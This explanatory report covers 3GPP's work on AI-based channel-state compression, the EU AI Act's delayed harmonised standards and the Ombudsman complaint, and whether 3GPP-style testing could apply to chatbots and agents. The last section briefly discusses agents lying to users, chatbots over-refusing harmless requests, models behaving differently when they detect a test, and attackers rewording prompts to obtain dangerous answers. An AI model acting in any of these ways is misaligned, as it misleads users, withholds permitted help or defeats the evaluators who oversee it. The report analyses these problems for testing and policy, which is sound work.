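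- **Dataset exchange:** 3GPP publishes a file format. The network vendor sends examples, each of which pairs a channel with the compressed message its decoder expects for that channel. The phone maker trains an encoder to produce such messages. The vendor reveals how its model behaves on those examples, but can keep the structure and parameters secret.

A published reference model protects trade secrets best, but everyone has to use the same code. Exchanging parameters or datasets lets a vendor adapt the code to a particular network, and datasets also let the vendor choose any model structure. But in the study's format, a dataset of 500,000 channels takes up about 1.7 gigabytes, whereas 500,000 eight-bit parameters take up half a megabyte. 3GPP plans to send both datasets and parameters outside the radio link.

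Separate training seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. The RAN1 moderator's summary quotes Release 18 study results for cases where the network vendor trained first and shared a dataset. Compared with training both halves together, accuracy fell by 0 to about 2% when the dataset contained the encoder's output before rounding, and by 0 to about 5% when it contained the rounded bits. The losses were generally larger if the two companies used different types of neural network.

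That gives phone makers a reason to ask what type of network the vendor used. By October 2025, Apple, Qualcomm, Xiaomi and several others wanted each dataset to come with a description of how the vendor's encoder divides up its input. ZTE opposed this, and Huawei, Ericsson and Panasonic objected more broadly to sharing model structure or design. The objectors were mostly companies that would have to disclose something, since Huawei, Ericsson and ZTE all sell base stations. Nokia also sells them but was willing to share some of this information.

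### The plenary takes all three

The radio plenary had planned to review the three methods at its December 2025 meeting in Baltimore. RAN4 told the plenary that a fully specified model was feasible and that the same encoder could supply the structure for parameter exchange. Five papers stated a preference, according to 3GPP's summary of the discussion (2025).

| Company | Reference model | Parameter exchange | Dataset exchange |
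|---|---|---|---|
| CATT and China Broadnet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Huawei | | | Yes |
| NTT Docomo | | Yes | |
| OPPO | | Yes | Yes (higher priority) |
| ZTE | Yes | Yes | |

The table gives an incomplete picture of 3GPP members' views, because Apple, Ericsson and Qualcomm do not appear in the summary, and vivo, Xiaomi and Spreadtrum wrote mainly about whether to lift or postpone the checkpoints. Huawei added that companies had not yet started evaluating a reference model, even though RAN4 had called it feasible.

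Because support was so scattered, the plenary went ahead with all three. Its draft letter to TSG SA, 3GPP's *(DRAFT) Reply LS on specification of dataset and model parameters exchange*, states that this decision does "NOT" mean 6G will have all three.

This is a typical result of consensus, and it postpones the problem for phone makers and operators. A phone whose maker supports only the reference model may connect to a base station whose vendor relies on datasets. Both could presumably fall back on the older codebook, but the user would then get no benefit from the AI. To make the feature work everywhere, a phone maker might have to support all three methods.

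The radio plenary also left TSG SA to decide whether the files would travel through the core network or the operator's management system, which different working groups are responsible for. TSG SA's draft answer, *Reply LS on specification of dataset and model parameters exchange* (3GPP, 2025), sets out two alternatives. TSG SA could let both groups finish their studies and decide in June 2026, or ask them to take up the work in their 6G studies.

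### Agreeing on the model in 2026

In February 2026, RAN1 was still discussing how many bits a phone should send. 3GPP's *FL summary 1 on CSI compression via two-sided model* (2026) includes simulations from many companies. In ZTE's simulations, the score for the strongest data stream rose from 0.75 with 64 bits to 0.82 with 128 and 0.92 with 384.

The same document shows why RAN4 needed a shared dataset. For 64 bits per stream, Futurewei reported a score of 0.62, vivo 0.77 and MediaTek 0.84. Each company used its own simulations, and they may have averaged over different streams, so MediaTek's encoder is not necessarily better than Futurewei's.

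RAN4 had already chosen a transformer as the reference model. The encoder should have no more than 500,000 parameters and need no more than 8 million calculations per report, so that it can run on a phone. 3GPP's *Ad-hoc minutes for NR_AIML_air_Ph2* (2026) record that in Dalian in May, the group took four processing blocks as the baseline for both encoder and decoder. A four-block encoder has about 278,000 parameters if it produces 64 numbers, and about 425,000 if it produces 192.

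The remaining disagreements were about small differences. OPPO found two blocks almost as good as four, but Ericsson and MediaTek thought two were too few. Qualcomm preferred three. Samsung wanted four because it had seen losses with longer messages. Apple proposed a larger decoder, which improved the average score by 1.8% in its simulations without adding work for the phone.

Rohde & Schwarz wanted to reuse its existing test equipment for 5G, so it asked for a decoder that was not too complex. The request is sensible, but it means the speed of test equipment may limit the accuracy of the model in the standard. Base station makers can still build better decoders for their own products.

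The group also disagreed about how one encoder should produce messages of different lengths. The simplest method is to cut off the end of a long message. Adding a separate output layer for each length raises scores for long messages by 3 to 10% but could push the encoder over the complexity limit. Huawei preferred cutting, partly because vendors will use the same structure when they exchange parameters. Before settling the dispute, the group had to agree on how to count complexity.

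RAN4 had also decided that the performance requirements would cover only two data streams, although the reference model will handle up to four. Weaker streams are harder to compress. In simulations by vivo with 64 bits per stream, the score was 0.77 for the first stream and 0.45 for the fourth. A phone could therefore pass with an encoder that handled the third and fourth streams badly. 3GPP (2026) plans to freeze the detailed Release 20 specifications in March 2027, which leaves little time to widen the tests.

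### Whether the gain justifies the trouble

Engineers at Nokia and Qualcomm have shown that separately trained models can work together over the air. Korpi, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Demonstrating Interoperable Channel State Feedback Compression with Machine Learning* and believe it is the first real-life demonstration between a phone vendor and a network vendor. Their prototype phone compressed 71,680 bits of channel information into 2,560 every 10 milliseconds, a ratio of 28 to 1.

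The two companies kept their models secret from each other by exchanging a dataset:

1. Qualcomm trained an encoder together with a temporary decoder of its own.
2. It ran a large set of channels through the encoder and recorded the compressed message for each. A dataset like this needs hundreds of thousands of examples.
3. It gave Nokia the channels and messages, plus the table of rounding levels.
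4. Nokia trained its own decoder to turn the messages back into channels.

The resulting pair outperformed a method without machine learning. Nokia also trained a single decoder to work with two Qualcomm encoders by adding an input that identifies which encoder produced the message. The shared decoder was about as accurate as separate ones, so a base station might not have to store a decoder for every phone maker. But Qualcomm built both encoders, so the experiment does not show that one decoder can serve rival chip makers whose data differ as much as the data in RAN4's study did.

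The demonstration was also easier than RAN4's case in one way, because it compressed each block of 224 numbers to 64, whereas RAN4's encoder has to compress 832 to 32. The phone maker sent the dataset to the network vendor, while Release 20 specifies the opposite direction. Korpi and colleagues expect both directions to perform similarly. They point out that if the network vendor trains first, a phone maker can retrain its encoder later without the vendor retraining the decoder.

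Rohde & Schwarz and Qualcomm announced another test in February 2025, in which laboratory equipment simulated the network. AI feedback gave 51% more throughput than the Type I codebook from Release 15, according to Pipeline's *Rohde & Schwarz Successfully Validates ML-Enhanced Channel-State Information Feedback With Qualcomm*. This is a weak comparison, because Type I is the most basic codebook in 5G. RAN4 uses a more accurate one, enhanced Type II, as its benchmark.

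The gain looks smaller against that benchmark. Samsung Research's *Large Scale AI CSI Compression for 6G FR3* reports that an encoder small enough for a phone improved SGCS by about 18% for the same number of bits. Samsung trained both halves itself and fine-tuned them together, which rival companies would find hard to do. Training the halves separately and requiring one model to suit every network would probably reduce that improvement.

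The case for simpler methods is therefore fairly good. An operator that keeps the older codebook doesn't have to match models, exchange datasets or maintain a test decoder. It can get more accurate reports by letting phones send more bits. An extra 64 bits every 5 milliseconds adds 12.8 kilobits per second for each phone, which is not much for one phone with a good signal but matters more when a cell is crowded or a phone is near the edge of coverage.

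Most users would also notice little difference. *Industrial Viewpoints on RAN Technologies for 6G* (Shafi, Larsson and colleagues, 2026) presents measurements from a commercial network in which 96% of data sessions were small. Sessions are often around 10 kilobytes, according to the paper. At 100 megabits per second, 10 kilobytes takes 0.8 milliseconds, so the session is over before the phone sends its next channel report. But 1% of the sessions carried 74% of the data, and delivering those more efficiently would free up capacity for everyone.

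The gain seems real but modest for 5G, where the older codebook already works well. AI compression is more likely to be worthwhile in 6G, because base stations with more antennas need longer reports. 3GPP may still find it useful to solve the matching problem in 5G first, since other two-sided models would have the same problem.

### What 3GPP has to freeze

To get repeatable results, RAN4 has to fix the structure of the test decoder, the value of each of its parameters, the rounding levels and the data. It has discussed whether to store the parameters as 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, and whether laboratories need a rounded version so that different testers get the same result. For an ordinary performance requirement, 3GPP specifies the test conditions and a pass mark, but here it also has to publish a trained neural network.

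The dataset is equally unusual in a standard. According to a draft from 3GPP's Dalian meeting (2026), each company will contribute 25,000 samples for every combination of system-level scenario, antenna arrangement and signal format, and 10,000 for each combination in a simpler kind of simulation. The system-level scenarios are cities with large and small cells, suburbs and countryside. A company that covers every combination for 16 and 32 antenna ports will contribute about 1.28 million samples. Companies will set aside 10% of the data for testing.

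All of this data is synthetic, so it contains no personal information. Korpi and colleagues warn that real measurements reveal something about a phone's surroundings. But a model trained on simulations may do worse in real conditions, and any mistake in the shared data would affect every company that relied on it. Before Dalian, vivo proposed taking 75% of the samples from the system-level simulations, which it thought would improve performance in the field.

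According to What the Spec, TSG SA referred a legal question about a training dataset upwards in June 2026. The question arose over an AI codec for speech at very low bit rates, but it is relevant here too. Speech data is probably the more difficult case, since it presumably includes recordings of real people. For simulated radio channels, the main questions would be who owns the companies' contributions, who corrects errors and who keeps the files available for as long as laboratories need them.

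Freezing the model also makes it harder to improve. A network vendor can retrain its decoder as long as it can still decode the messages existing phones send. If the vendor finds a better code, those phones can't use it until their makers train new encoders. RAN1's solution is a pairing ID, a label that phones use to identify which dataset or model a base station's decoder matches. A new decoder that is incompatible with the old dataset gets a new label. The operator then has to keep the old decoder running too, or let older phones go back to the codebook.

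The reference model has the same problem on a larger scale, since 3GPP can't replace it without changing the test and asking every company to train against the new version. 3GPP may need more models anyway as the number of antennas grows. In Dalian, nine companies wanted a separate model for base stations with 64 or 128 ports, rather than an extension of the one for 16 and 32. Each new model would need its own data, simulations and agreement on parameters. 3GPP is therefore likely to update its reference models much less often than companies could improve their own.

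## What happened when EU law relied on AI standards

A weak requirement in 3GPP usually means somewhat slower service for phone users. Under the EU's AI Act, consensus bodies write the standards meant to keep AI systems from harming people's health, safety and rights. The first of these standards took legal effect in October 2026, 18 months after the original deadline for the whole set. It covers how a company manages quality but doesn't specify how accurate or safe its AI systems have to be.

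### How a standard gains legal effect

The Act's heaviest duties fall on providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop or sell AI for purposes such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. The Act states these duties as essential requirements, in general terms. A system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, but the Act gives no figure. The EU has written product laws this way since 1985, as the European Commission explains in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Standards bodies supply the technical detail, in five steps:

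1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request. For AI it named ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
2. JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards. An annex to each one shows which clause covers which part of the Act.
3. National standards bodies put the draft out for public comment, a stage called the enquiry, and vote on it.
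4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request.
5. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows it then has a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers.

The presumption shifts the burden of proof. For example, a regulator may suspect that a hiring tool is too inaccurate. If the provider followed a cited standard on accuracy, the regulator has to show that the tool breaks the law anyway. Otherwise, the provider has to show that the tool complies. Providers may use other methods, including ones they develop themselves, but then they lose this advantage.

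The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, an outside check that 3GPP's specifications don't have. Seven Commission officials observe JTC 21 but do not draft. For the final review, they will use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Its criteria include reproducible tests, and requirements on the product's design and properties rather than the company's competence or resources. These criteria are similar to those used in RAN4, 3GPP's radio performance group.

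The Commission has less control over a standard after citing it. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object, but the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### How JTC 21 decides

In 3GPP, a company can object and vote in its own name. In JTC 21, experts join through their national standards bodies and argue over the text in working groups, but only the national bodies vote. A chip maker that wants to stop a clause has to persuade national bodies to oppose it. This makes it harder for two companies to block a protection, as Samsung and OPPO briefly did in 3GPP's security group, but a large company can still work through several national committees at once.

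JTC 21 also gives a formal role to groups that 3GPP leaves out. EU law recognises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. According to a presentation by CEN-CENELEC (2026), they can send experts to any working group, comment on drafts, and publish an opinion that voters see while a ballot is open. They are only observers in the committee itself, but the small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for risk management and quality management.

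Members of 3GPP and JTC 21 have different incentives to finish. A 3GPP member cannot sell a new feature until the specification exists, so delay costs it money. A provider of hiring software can sell its product without a harmonised standard, and may welcome a delay to its legal duties. There is no public evidence that anyone slowed JTC 21 down on purpose, but the committee's confidentiality rules would make such evidence hard to find.

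### Late standards and a later law

The Commission sent its first request for standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The Act was published in July 2024, so the committee spent more than a year writing standards for an unfinished law. In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems that one would expect near the start of a project, with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

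A second request in 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to begin, so providers would have had no time to apply the standards even if JTC 21 had met it. In the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials that September, the committee's secretariat expected the first standards in the second half of 2026. It blamed the technical complexity, the time needed to reach consensus, and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard.

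In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes:

- A small group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments".
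- If the enquiry on a draft was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote that normally follows. JTC 21 would deal with the comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

One objection is that these measures weaken consensus, which is the main reason to trust a standards body with such work. Experts outside the small group see the text only when it is nearly finished and changes are unwelcome. Dropping the formal vote matters more. Suppose a consumer organisation points out during the enquiry that a clause lets providers choose easy test cases. Normally the committee would have to consider the comment before the final vote, and national bodies could vote against the standard if they disliked the committee's response. Without that vote, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard with the faulty clause, and providers could rely on it once the Commission had cited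 the standard.

Any 3GPP member can force a vote on a working agreement, whereas the European shortcut removes a vote. CEN-CENELEC defends the shortcut by pointing out that the enquiry remains open to everyone, that the working groups still see each draft, and that it consulted the consumer, union and other organisations first. National bodies can still reject a draft at the enquiry. The shortcut seems tolerable if JTC 21 revises the standard quickly, but the committee's record gives little reason to expect that.

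In a regulation of 8 July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028. The regulation's second recital cites "the delayed preparation of standards".

The Commission originally proposed that the duties start only once standards or other support were available. That would have been fair to companies that needed guidance, but it would also have given anyone who wanted to postpone the law a reason to prolong the drafting. Fixed dates are better in this respect. Still, the public has already lost more than a year of legal protection because the drafters were late. Late standards have affected hiring tools much as 3GPP's late tests affected AI features in phones.

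### One standard cited, the rest in progress

The first standard completed is EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. These are the policies, responsibilities and records a company uses to make sure its products meet requirements. JTC 21 could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard, because the Commission had ruled it unsuitable, partly for its different concept of risk.

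CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. National bodies apparently did hold a formal vote on this one, since its catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June.

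A company that follows EN 18286 can therefore claim a presumption of conformity only for the Act's requirement to have a quality management system. It still has to show in some other way that its AI system is accurate, secure and open to human oversight.

The other standards are at various stages ("prEN" marks a draft):

| Document | Subject | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
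| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent to enquiry in May; publication listed for January 2027 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent to enquiry in May; publication listed for March 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent to enquiry in May |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Separate project since August 2026 |

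The risk management draft shows how long each stage can take. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that JTC 21 finished it in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry. It went to enquiry in May, and Germany's public comment period ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). If CEN and CENELEC publish it at the end of March and the Commission takes three months to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, providers will have about five months to apply it before their duties begin.

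The last three rows of the table belong to JTC 21's trustworthiness framework, which it has divided into separate parts. Accuracy appears to be the furthest behind, although it is probably the easiest of the subjects to express as a number. It became a separate project only on 4 August 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

### Who could fail a company, and on what

A laboratory can fail a phone on a 3GPP performance test without knowing how the manufacturer organises its engineers. An auditor of a quality system instead reads records and interviews staff to check whether the company follows its own procedures.

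The published drafts contain material for both, but much more for the auditor.

| Provision | Could a laboratory fail the product? | Could an auditor fail the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management: identify the legal requirements for each system and review them regularly | No | Yes, if it has no record of a review |
| Quality management: have a documented strategy for complying with the law | No | Yes, if the strategy is missing or incomplete |
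| Risk management: set objective criteria for acceptable risk | Only against the company's own criteria | Yes, if it set none or ignored them |
| Cybersecurity: test the system against adversarial attacks | Yes, if there is a fixed pass mark | Yes, if it did no testing |
| Cybersecurity: use another measure where a technique is not reasonably attainable | Only if the substitute has a measurable goal | Yes, if the documentation does not justify the choice |

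The first two provisions, from the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, are about the company rather than its product. A provider could keep an excellent list of its legal duties and still sell a hiring tool that rejects qualified people at random. Later clauses cover verification and validation, so an auditor could ask for test results, but the company would need another source to determine what result is good enough.

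The May 2026 draft of the risk management standard, in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Suppose two companies sell hiring tools. One lets the rate of wrongful rejections differ between men and women by at most one percentage point, and the other allows five. A laboratory measures a gap of three points in both tools. The first company has broken its own rule and the second has complied, although both tools treat applicants equally badly.

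The second company doesn't have complete freedom. Under the draft, providers are to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and an annex covers objective evidence for their criteria. An auditor could object that five points is far more than competitors allow. But that would be a judgement about the company's reasoning, and two auditors could easily disagree.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had worried that standards committees would make value judgements that belong to legislators. JTC 21 has largely left the judgement of how much discrimination is tolerable to the provider, which has a commercial interest in the answer. The committee's choice is understandable, since nobody elected its members to decide this. But the result is worse than the critics feared, because a committee would at least have chosen one threshold for everyone, which the public could have debated.

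The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, comes closest to a product test. It has clauses on resistance to poisoned training data, adversarial testing and acceptance criteria, and its stated scope includes objective criteria for deciding whether a solution achieves its goal. In an adversarial test, a laboratory could make small changes to 1,000 images that a system classifies correctly, then count how many the system gets wrong. If the standard set a limit of, say, 50 errors, the laboratory could fail a product that exceeded it, but letting the provider set the limit would give the standard the same weakness as the one on risk management.

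Logging should also be testable in a laboratory. A tester can trigger an event the system has to record, then check whether the record exists and is accurate.

It is unclear how many companies will face an outside auditor. Under Article 43 of the Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own conformity before putting the systems on the market. The EN 18286 draft's definition of an audit also includes internal audits. For many companies, the first outsider to examine the process may be a regulator responding to a complaint.

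### The case for regulating the process

Article 17 of the Act requires providers to have a quality management system, and a standard for such a system has to set requirements on the company. EN 18286 therefore seems to breach the Commission's own checklist, which asks for requirements on the product instead, but the legislators created that conflict. Article 17 would not justify setting requirements on the company in standards for accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, which are properties of the product.

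A process standard also has advantages. EN 18286 applies to every sector, from hiring software to devices that detect when an elderly person has fallen. No single pass mark would suit both, but every provider can reasonably be required to name someone responsible, keep test results and investigate complaints. These duties also go out of date slowly, as Roberts and Ziosi argued.

A process standard can also cover what happens after a product goes on sale, where 3GPP's tests are weakest. The EN 18286 draft has clauses on changes to AI systems, monitoring after sale, serious incidents and suppliers. Suppose the maker of a fall detector retrains its model, and the new version misses falls by people in wheelchairs. The laboratory that tested the old version would not find out, but a company with a working quality system should test the new version before releasing it, and should notice the complaints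 if its tests missed the problem.

ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work, helped to write EN 18286 and supports it. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC values the standard for turning legal requirements into verifiable processes. This support counts in the standard's favour because ANEC has no obvious interest in making things easy for providers. Records also help after an accident, because a regulator who finds that a company skipped its own tests has a much stronger case than one who can only show that the product failed.

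EN 18286 describes a quality system, which helps a company meet its requirements consistently. But if nobody has decided how accurate a fall detector must be, the company can consistently meet a low target of its own. CEN-CENELEC therefore goes too far when it writes in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything". EN 18286 will be much more useful once good standards exist for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

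### The complaint to the Ombudsman

By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, corporations and consultancies made up 55% of JTC 21's members. The group complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that the Commission was failing to make the process transparent and balanced. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the representation of other interests.

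The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and said the Commission must monitor their development in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it ruled that the public has an overriding interest in access to these standards. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the public should also be able to see who writes them.

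The European Commission replied in February 2026 that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so drafts and minutes are not part of EU law. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which own the copyright and sell standards through their members. It also said it had no documents showing who the experts worked for. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

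The legal argument may well be correct, but it gives the public a right to the text only once the text has become difficult to change. The enquiry partly makes up for this, since anyone can comment on a draft, but a reader of the draft can't tell which company asked for a clause or what the committee rejected.

To describe the committee's make-up, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents account for more than half of the experts. This appears to contradict Corporate Europe Observatory's figures, but both could be roughly right. They cover different samples, and a self-employed consultant might count as an independent in one and as a consultant in the other. Outsiders cannot resolve the discrepancy without a public list of affiliations.

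The Commission also pointed to its funding for participation, which averages €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation and covers all their work on standards. It acknowledged that such organisations still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that important questions about transparency remained. She noted that the court had not decided whether the public may see minutes and lists of participants, and asked to meet the Commission about its legal powers. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account, reviews the substance of their standards and is working to involve civil society. But she encouraged it to press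 those bodies to be more open and suggested ways to do so.

The Commission won the case, though Corporate Europe Observatory gained some support for its main demand. The suggestions do not bind CEN or CENELEC, which are private organisations, but the Commission has leverage because it writes the requests, funds some of the work and decides which standards to cite. It could, for example, make publishing affiliations a condition of its next request.

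### General-purpose models

None of these standards is meant for the large models behind chatbots. The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission's request to JTC 21 covers only high-risk systems. The Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Providers can use it to help show that they comply, but it does not give them a presumption of conformity, which the Commission says only harmonised standards provide.

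The code also relies partly on process. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the code's Commitment 8, under which a provider must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking the most serious risks. The provider must also give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. An auditor could check whether a company had filled these roles, but testing its models would not show this. Other parts of the code cover evaluating the models themselves.

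Under the Act, providers can rely on the code until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists. The Commission would first have to request one. For high-risk systems, 41 months passed between its first request and the first citation of a standard. At that pace, a request sent in January 2027 would lead to a cited standard in June 2030.

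## Whether the 3GPP method would carry over to general-purpose AI

In autumn 2026 ETSI and two of its 3GPP partners, Korea's TTA and Japan's TTC, signed a letter of intent in Seoul to explore a global partnership that would write AI standards the way 3GPP writes mobile ones. TeleSemana's *ETSI, TTA y TTC firman una carta de intención* (2026) gives its provisional name as the AI Partnership Project. The industry-led partnership would co-ordinate standards on interoperability, a human-centred approach and *seguridad*, a Spanish word that can mean safety or security.

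The letter commits the three bodies to very little. Telecompaper's *ETSI to explore 3GPP-inspired AI standards partnership with Japanese, South Korean peers* reports that it opens the way for preliminary activities. The letter sets no deadline for deciding whether to create the partnership and names no technologies, applications or test methods. ETSI had already been working more closely with both partners. It renewed its agreement with TTA in March 2025 and held a workshop with TTC in March 2026, where officials from the European Commission and Japan's communications ministry spoke (ETSI, *From vision to action*, 2026).

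Four of 3GPP's seven partners did not sign: America's ATIS, China's CCSA, India's TSDSI and Japan's ARIB. The American and Chinese absences matter most, because companies in those two countries build most of the strongest models. The effort could still succeed, since foreign companies can join ETSI directly and the missing bodies could join later, as TSDSI joined 3GPP years after it began. Bettina Funk, who chairs ETSI's general assembly, acknowledged that regions do not always share priorities for AI standards and suggested concentrating on standards that meet specific needs.

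The partnership would also have competition. In June 2026, Korea's national standards agency signed a pact on AI with its counterparts in Singapore, the UK, Australia and Canada (Jhoo, 2026, *5 nations sign AI alliance pact to shape global tech rules*). Thirty countries have joined an AI co-operation organisation that China proposed, according to *China calls for cooperation on AI with foundation of WAICO* (Barton). GSMA and the ITU signed their own letter of intent on AI for telecoms in November, also without funding or a timeline (de Looper, 2026, *GSMA and ITU sign letter of intent on telecom AI*). Unlike phone makers, which must follow 3GPP's specifications to sell a 5G phone, AI companies can sell a chatbot without following any of these bodies.

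### What 3GPP had that AI developers may lack

Six conditions helped 3GPP write tests for AI in the radio link. AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, meet more of these conditions than chatbots do.

| Condition | AI in the radio link | Chatbots | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products must connect to be sold | Yes | Mostly no | Increasingly |
| An older method serves as baseline and fallback | Yes | Only for particular uses | For actions that someone can undo |
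| Members agree on a numerical score | Yes | For some abilities, not for safety as a whole | For identity and permissions, not for judgement |
| Test conditions are fixed | Yes, though narrow | Possible, but attackers will depart from them | Harder, because the tools vary too |
| Laboratories have independent equipment | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Products need a certificate before sale | Often, because operators ask for one | Not generally | Not generally |

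### Connecting to other companies' products

An agent that books a hotel has to exchange messages with the hotel's software, so the agent's maker has a commercial reason to use a common format. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools and data, and Google's A2A connects agents to each other. OpenAI had largely stayed out of formal standards work, but it now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, which works on MCP, as do Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. According to *韓, 에이전틱 AI 글로벌 표준 경쟁 합류…ETRI, AAIF 가입* (박, 2026), the Korean research institute ETRI joined the foundation in August 2026 to take part in standardising such protocols from an early stage.

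Some buyers want safety features in these interfaces. *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III*, from the operators' group NGMN, lists secure agent identity, auditable execution and practical human controls among operators' needs. NGMN expects large-scale adoption to depend less on how capable a particular model is than on whether the industry can agree on common approaches.

Suppose a hotel accepts bookings only from AI agents with a signed credential, which identifies the customer and allows the agent to spend up to €500. A company whose agents lacked the credential would lose sales. The hotel would have its own reason to check the credential, because it loses money when a customer disowns a booking. A laboratory could test the limit by having an agent try to spend €501.

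The credential would not stop the agent from lying to its user about cheaper rooms, because a lie and a truthful answer fit the same message format. A chatbot that explains how to make a weapon also still works with other products. Someone outside the company therefore has to enforce the requirements to refuse dangerous requests and be honest with users.

Even for agents, companies have less reason to settle on one standard than they do in radio. A phone needs suitable circuits for each radio technology, whereas a software company can often support a second agent protocol with an update. An agent can also bypass the protocols by operating a website made for people. ABI Research's *AI in 6G* notes that no 3GPP deadline forces a choice between MCP, A2A and AGNTCY, a rival project led by Cisco. It advises mobile operators to make interoperability between vendors' agents a condition of purchase,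 which seems the most promising way to push companies towards a common standard.

### Baselines and fallback

RAN4 could ask whether an AI feature performed at least as well as the method it replaced, but a general-purpose model replaces many methods at once. A shop can compare how well a chatbot and its own staff answer questions about refunds, but a good result would be no evidence about the quality of the chatbot's medical advice.

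A baseline is available for some dangerous abilities. To measure how much a model adds to the danger, researchers can give one group of novices the model and another only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a harmless task that resembles part of making a weapon. But the trials are slow, and a developer would have to repeat them for each more capable model.

Fallback works in radio because a phone's prediction has no effect until the base station uses it. A company can do something similar by holding the payments an agent initiates until a person approves them. It can also return the work to human staff if the agent does badly, provided it still employs them. But it cannot recall an explanation that a user has already read. A standard for agents could require approval for any irreversible action, and a laboratory could test whether the agent waits for that approval.

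### Scores and test conditions

3GPP's members agreed to score a reconstructed radio channel by its similarity to the true one. A single score doesn't work for testing whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, because a chatbot that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Testers also have to count the harmless requests it refuses.

Suppose model A refuses 99% of dangerous requests and 10% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 97% and 1%. If 100 requests in a million are dangerous, A answers one of them and refuses about 100,000 harmless requests, while B answers three and refuses about 10,000. Which model is better depends on how much harm a dangerous answer could do, and laboratory tests can't settle that judgement. The committee would have to make it, or leave it to the developer as JTC 21 did with acceptable risk.

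Honesty is harder to score because a tester can establish that a statement is false, but the false statement may be a mistake. To show deception, the tester has to set up a case in which the model has the correct information and some incentive to misstate it. Testers can build such cases, but a model may behave differently if it detects that the situation is artificial. RAN4 avoided a similar problem by giving phones the same configuration in every test.

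Test conditions can also change a score greatly. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 puzzles with a laboratory's standard software and 95 with software that the model's developer adapted for the test. Both scores are useful, because the first allows a fair comparison between models and the second shows what the model can do with suitable help. If a technical standard required only a score, each company could choose which software to use.

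The more serious difficulty for safety is that people adapt to the model. Buildings that block a phone's signal don't change in response to the phone, but people who want a dangerous answer try one wording after another until they get it. A success rate measured on fixed questions gives a regulator little evidence of how well the model resists these attempts. A better test would give skilled attackers a fixed amount of time and record what they achieved, but two teams could easily get different results.

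### Laboratories and certificates

A laboratory testing a phone has the phone in its own chamber, whereas one testing a chatbot usually sends questions to the developer's servers. This is cheap, and almost anyone can do it. But the developer can see the questions and might change the model the next day, so the laboratory needs a contract that keeps the tested version available.

ETSI has a working group on methods for testing and certifying AI, whose aims include continuous conformity assessment. For products that change often, this would work better than a single test before sale. ETSI has also published a framework for scoring data quality, which builds on a system that TTA helped develop, according to Telecompaper's *ETSI introduces data quality metrics framework to build trust in AI*. Data quality is easier to measure than a model's behaviour, but a model trained on excellent data can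 still help with a cyberattack.

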